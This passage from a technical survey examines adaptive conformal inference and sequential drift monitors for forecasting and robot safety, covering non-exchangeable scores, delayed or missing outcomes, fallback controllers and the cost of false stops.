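The five data streams covered electricity transformers (two streams), weather, electricity use and road traffic, and each had between 12,922 and 52,117 test steps. Han and Qu tested three versions of the system: the full one, one without the drift response, and one with a simpler learner in place of the filter. They ran each version on every stream with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs on data without added errors. If the scores had been exchangeable, about 7 runs at most should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

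| Scores the monitor received | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| Independent random scores | at most 1 of 60 |
| Scores of the full adapting system on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 |
| Scores from the five real streams | 135 of 135 |

The synthetic data show that an adapting system can trigger its own monitor when nothing outside the system has changed. The random scores rule out the monitor's construction as the cause.

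The real streams are harder to interpret, because Han and Qu don't claim that they were stationary. Electricity use changes with the seasons, so some of the alarms may mark real change. But if a monitor raises an alarm in every run, an operator can't use it to tell which runs need attention. Han and Qu also replayed the p-values through two other detectors, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

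*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, found several causes. In the synthetic test, the filter was still learning how noisy the data were, so its scores rose gradually. The eleven versions that learned the noise level online, with the usual warm-up, raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed did so in one to three. On the real streams, however, holding the noise level fixed made no difference.

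Overlap is another cause, because the filter receives a set of 96 outcomes at every step and 95 of them also belong to the next set. Each score is therefore a moving sum, and Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable even if the forecaster is perfect and the noise is independent. In a simulation that changed only the overlap, the wealth crossed the threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, up from 2 or 3. The real data also contribute. Wealth computed from the errors of the frozen models, with no learner attached, crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the scores were rescaled by their recent spread.

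The robot's scores would overlap in the same way if it recorded, ten times a second, its largest error over the next five seconds. Using one score per crossing removes the overlap. In these experiments, spacing the forecasts 96 steps apart also removes it. With that spacing, the live monitor raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs instead of all 45, still well above the roughly two that a 5% limit would allow.

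Spacing also slows detection. Suppose 5% of crossings fail in dry weather and nearly all fail in the rain. A fair bet on a failure rate of 0.99 multiplies the wealth by 19.8 at each failure, so the wealth passes 1,000 after three failed crossings, whereas the monitor that counted single steps took two or three seconds.

### When the alarm does the damage

An unnecessary alarm matters only because of how the system responds to it. On the weather stream, a short disturbance raised the filter's squared error at one step to about 9,800 without the monitor and 115,500 with it. Errors had been unusually large for a while before that step, and the monitor had raised an alarm every five to ten steps throughout. These alarms kept the filter in drift mode, so it overreacted to the disturbance. These figures are for one forecasting model. With the other two, the error grew so large that Han and Qu's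 software aborted all six runs.

According to the follow-up, the partial reset caused most of the damage. With the full response, 60 of 450 runs diverged, compared with one of 450 when the reset was removed. In those runs, the filter also received all 96 outcomes at once, which is impossible in deployment. When outcomes arrived with realistic delays, two of 450 runs diverged, though the full response still had the largest error of the four main versions on the weather stream.

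Han and colleagues also ran tests with a sustained change added to the data. Within 960 steps, a detector monitoring the frozen models' errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with the change and in none of the matching runs without it. It raised no alarms when monitoring the adapting filter's errors. This supports the earlier advice to monitor raw errors that adaptation doesn't affect, although the detector has no valid false-alarm guarantee because those errors depend on one another.

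The failure of exchangeability therefore hurts the monitor far more than it hurts ACI, whose bound on average coverage would have held on all of these streams. But that bound applies only to the prediction sets, and adapting the forecaster online can still fail. With realistic feedback, the Kalman filter's forecasts were worse than the frozen models' in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Outcomes that arrive late

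ACI has no such advantage when outcomes arrive late. The robot can check its disc for a tenth of a second ahead almost at once, but its planner also needs a disc for one second ahead. By the time the outcome for that disc arrives, the robot has issued nine more one-second discs.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of ACI in which the level for step t + τ depends on the level and the outcome at step t. With τ = 10, this amounts to ten separate copies of ACI that take turns. Each copy obeys the usual bound, and adding them up gives

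|average miss rate − α| ≤ τ × (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

if all copies start at the same level. The average still converges to the target, but it takes ten times as long. For the robot, the bound guarantees an average within 0.01 of the target after five hours instead of half an hour. Bursts also grow, because each copy can miss 23 times in a row without learning from the other nine. Together they allow 230 misses in a row, or 23 seconds.

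Most of that increase comes from keeping the copies separate. If the robot kept a single level and applied each outcome as it came in, at most nine outcomes would be outstanding whenever it issued a disc. The longest run of misses from a level of 0.1 would then be 32, or 3.2 seconds.

Late outcomes also worsen coverage at individual steps. El Halabi and Brandt extend Gibbs and Candès's Theorem 4.2 to late outcomes, replacing the movement of the ideal level over one step with its movement over τ steps. In the earlier example, where the ideal level moved by 0.1 every 17 minutes, the limit on the root-mean-square gap rises from 6.7 percentage points to about 12, even with the best step size.

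The effect of a delay also depends on how long an error remains useful for predicting later ones. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which the dependence between errors fades. If the correlation between the robot's errors falls by a factor of e every half second, the ratio for a one-second delay is 2 and the remaining correlation is about 0.14, so the latest outcome helps little in predicting the next one. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, and less well when only their sizes were correlated.

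Late outcomes do less harm to a betting monitor. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that the monitor's false-alarm guarantee survives if the misses are independent, the system stays fixed and the delays don't depend on the outcomes. Under the paper's procedure, the monitor processes outcomes in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before the next batch. The robot's alarm would then sound nine steps later. But delays often do depend on the outcome. A pedestrian who darts behind a van causes a miss and also stays hidden for a while, so the misses arrive later than the hits.

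### Outcomes that never arrive

Sometimes the pedestrian doesn't reappear at all, so the robot can't check whether its prediction missed. The usual remedy is to leave the working level unchanged at those steps. ACI's guarantee then covers only the steps with a known outcome.

Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, show how little this says about the other steps. They study forecasts for one member of a group, such as a Tokyo share, when the outcomes of related members are already known. Suppose a share π of outcomes is revealed and the miss rate among them is m. The overall miss rate can then lie anywhere between

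πm and πm + (1 − π).

If the robot sees the pedestrian on 80% of steps and its prediction misses on 10% of those, the true miss rate is between 8% and 28%. More data can't narrow this range, because misses on the other steps "leave no trace in the observed data". To conclude that the true rate is 10%, the engineer has to assume that hits and misses are equally likely to be seen. Tu and Giesecke report that their method still worked when they broke this assumption in tests. They could check because they had hidden the outcomes themselves, but an engineer in the field doesn't have the unseen outcomes.

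The limits on bursts of misses no longer hold either. If mud covers the camera for ten seconds, the robot can miss 100 times in a row without changing ACI's level or the wealth of a monitor that counts misses. It would be worse if the software recorded an unseen pedestrian as a hit. The level would then rise from 0.1 to 1 in three minutes, as it did at the red light, and the discs would be at their smallest when the robot could see again.

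Adaptive conformal methods can sometimes be adapted to missing outcomes. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends quantile tracking and ACI to robots that get a correct answer only when a human expert provides one. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a correction for cases where some outcomes are more likely to be revealed than others. The correction divides each update by the probability that the outcome would be revealed.

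Suppose the robot spends half its time in the open, where it sees 90% of outcomes and misses 5% of the time, and half among parked cars, where it sees 30% and misses 25% of the time. Three quarters of the outcomes it sees come from the open, so the observed miss rate is 10%, while the true rate is 15%. Dividing each update by the probability of seeing the outcome corrects for this imbalance. The drawback is that the level moves in larger jumps, and a miss among the parked cars now lowers it by 0.015 instead of 0.0045. The engineer must also know the probabilities, and the correction fails if misses are harder to see than hits in the same place.

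In other systems, the true answer is revealed only if the prediction set contains it, a case that *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies. A robot that searched for the pedestrian only inside its disc would be an example. It could detect a miss, which is enough to update the level, but it could not measure the size of the error. If it also refreshed its calibration data, as Gibbs and Candès advise, the largest errors would never be included, and the level would have to keep falling to compensate.

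A system's actions can determine which outcomes it observes. A bank that responds to an alarm by refusing loans no longer finds out who would have repaid, so it can't learn from new cases whether the alarm was false. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lets the learner gather information by making a query on some rounds instead of issuing a prediction set. If answers can be up to n rounds late, the method runs n copies of itself in turn, which multiplies its bound on regret by the cube root of n, or about 2.2 for ten rounds.

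### Monitors that need no outcomes

Unlike ACI, a monitor can track something other than the outcomes. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that outcomes are usually unavailable at detection time, which rules out many early methods and leaves statistics of the inputs to monitor. But a test of the robot's camera images alone will also react to harmless changes, such as a new coat of paint on a shopfront.

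In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect only harmful changes. They adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which requires outcomes and raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit for the average loss in use exceeds an upper limit for the loss on the original data by more than a tolerance. They replace the true errors with estimates from a second model, which predicts the size of the main model's error from the input.

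Such a model is usually inaccurate, so Amoukou and colleagues use it only to separate large errors from small ones. On data with known outcomes, they choose one threshold for the true error and one for the predicted error, so that few flagged cases have a small true error. In use, the monitor counts flagged cases and raises an alarm when their share has clearly risen. The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, on average over the run so far, flagged cases with a small true error are no more common than in the original data. Low sun could violate this assumption by making many images look difficult even though the true error on them is small. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but checking for them requires the true outcomes, which the robot doesn't have.

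Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on artificial shifts in four data sets, made by removing certain groups from the training data and bringing them back later. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they fed the predicted errors directly into the original monitor, it detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. In a harder test, they used US census data from 2014 to train one model per state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the direct version.

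The error model can detect only the kinds of difficulty that its training data contained. If nobody collected outcomes in the rain, nothing in its training would lead it to flag a wet pavement. It would also fail to flag pedestrians who have learned that the robot always gives way, because they look the same as before. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for ACI, which can't adjust its level without them. The monitor can keep working without them, but it then relies on an assumption that nobody can test in use.

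### What an infinite disc makes the robot do

ACI never tells the robot to stop, but it still needs a safe action for when an infinite disc leaves the planner without a path. Otherwise, the robot's next move depends on the software's default, which may brake, repeat the last command or crash.

If a robot brakes by default when its prediction disc is infinite, ACI is also a detect-and-stop method, but nobody has chosen when it stops or for how long. For example, for the robot with 19 dry-weather calibration walks, at least 60% of the discs must be infinite in the rain to keep the miss rate at 10%. Each infinite disc counts as a hit, so long-run coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but at least two thirds of the hits come while the robot is standing still.

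An engineer could cap the disc at two metres so that the planner usually finds a path. Tu and Giesecke make a similar change, replacing the infinite set with one based on the largest score in the rest of the group. They point out that the level then has no automatic lower limit, because the largest permitted set can also miss. Their proof also assumes that, given the past, the largest set misses with a probability below α by some fixed margin.

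If this condition holds for the robot, the cap adds few misses to the bound. When the two-metre disc has a miss probability of at most 5%, the same argument limits the expected excess to about 23 misses, compared with 21 for infinite discs. If the condition fails, the error in the level can become very large. Suppose the capped disc misses 30% of the time during a ten-minute storm. The level falls to about −5.9, and even if the robot never misses again, it will use two-metre discs for 20 minutes after the storm.

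Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, deal with the safe action more openly. Their controller predicts a safety value for each possible action and accepts only actions whose predicted value exceeds a margin. ACI sets the margin, but the update depends on how serious a miss was:

δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ(α − err(t) × (1 + βc(t))).

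Here δ(t) is the working level, and c(t) is the loss from a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average loss is at most α/β.

Keeping the robot's average cost below 0.01 with α = 0.1 requires β = 10. The most severe miss then lowers the level by 0.0545, as much as twelve ordinary misses, and the level may need 109 hits, or 11 seconds, to return to zero, compared with nine hits under standard ACI. Severe misses therefore lead to longer periods of maximum caution.

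In simulations of 10,000 steps, the method had fewer violations than standard ACI on all four control problems tested. On one, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, violations fell from 5.98% of steps to 1.53% with α = 0.1 and the average cost fell by about four fifths, but the task score was about 7% worse. The comparison was demanding because the tasks rewarded the controller for leaving the permitted region.

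The guarantees assume that the controller can always find an acceptable action. Wu, Ong and colleagues justify this with a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering. This makes the fallback explicit, whereas standard ACI leaves it to the software's default, but it doesn't fully establish the assumption. The learned model may predict a value below the margin even when braking is safe, and then the proof doesn't apply. For a vehicle that can neither brake nor hover safely, the assumption has no support.

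### Fallbacks prepared in advance

A safer design computes the fallback before the robot needs it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead and re-plans at every step. Each plan must keep a fallback available that ends in a region from which the system can recover. When the monitor raises an alarm, the controller carries out the fallback it prepared one step earlier. By the paper's theorem, if the planning problem has a solution at the start and there is no alarm then, it has a solution at every step until the alarm, and the system respects its constraints at all times, including after the alarm.

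The plan from the last step before the alarm must therefore still be sound. But CUSUM takes about 14 steps to detect that the robot's discs miss half the time, and by then the latest fallback is also based on discs that are too small. The engineer needs either a monitor that reacts to a single bad estimate, which will raise more false alarms, or a fallback with enough margin for the errors that occur during the delay.

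*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses a stored backup without a statistical monitor. For each proposed action, the filter samples many possible continuations and checks whether at least one is safe. If so, it allows the action and stores the best continuation as the new backup. If not, it blocks the action and takes the next step of the old backup. In the paper's single-robot experiment, every backup ends with the robot stopped.

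This works at all times only if the planning horizon is longer than the time needed to stop. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs one second, or ten steps, to stop. A car moving at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds, and its forecasts have to be reliable for that long.

The filter also limits needless interventions by overriding the controller only when safe continuations are probably rare. For example, if one continuation in a hundred were safe, the chance that 299 independent samples would all be unsafe would be below 5%. But the safety proof assumes that the filter can predict exactly how the system moves, and that a stopped robot stays safe. The second assumption is reasonable at the edge of a pavement but not in a traffic lane.

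### What a false stop costs

How readily a system should stop depends on what a stop costs. Let the harm from one step with outdated discs be 1 and the cost of a stop S. Suppose that a harmful change begins with probability c per step, and that a CUSUM monitor with threshold b needs ln(b)/D steps to detect it. False stops occur at most once every b steps on average, so the cost per step from false stops and delay is at most about

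S/b + c × ln(b)/D.

This is smallest when b = S × D/c. The table uses the earlier case, where the miss rate jumps to 0.5 and so D is 0.511, and assumes one change every ten hours of operation. It compares a robot that can pull over, where a stop is no worse than one bad step, with a car on a motorway without a hard shoulder, where a stop is 1,000 times as bad.

| | Robot that can pull over | Car that cannot |
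|---|---|---|
| Best average time between false stops | 5 hours | 5,100 hours |
| Detection delay | 24 steps | 37 steps |
| Cost of false stops, per change | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the delay, per change | 24 | 37 |
| Cost of the justified stop | 1 | 1,000 |

If the car used the robot's threshold, false stops would add nearly 2,000 to its loss per change. The higher threshold avoids almost all of that loss and adds 13 or 14 steps of delay. As long as the monitor's guarantee holds, avoiding false stops therefore adds little loss even for the car, and most of its loss comes from stopping when the alarm is right.

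That stop is still worthwhile if the alternative is an hour of rain with outdated discs, which would add a loss of 36,000. But if the car can reach an exit in less than 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, it should drive on, preferably more slowly. Similarly, an aircraft 30 seconds from touchdown may have too little time left for a change of plan to be worth the risk.

This calculation does not hold for dependent data. When Han and Qu replayed their streams through a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms. Exchangeable data would have produced between 1.3 and 5.2, depending on the length of the stream. If the robot and the car had a hundred times as many false stops as the guarantee allows, the false stops would add about 200 per change to the loss of each, far more than the delay does. Han and Qu conclude that the missing piece is a response whose loss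 stays bounded when the alarm is false.

ACI has no setting for how bad a stop would be. The target, the step size and the amount of calibration data determine how often discs are infinite, and engineers usually choose these for other reasons. With the settings that made about 45% of the discs infinite in unchanged weather, a robot on a pavement would be slow and annoying, but the car on the motorway would keep braking in a live lane.
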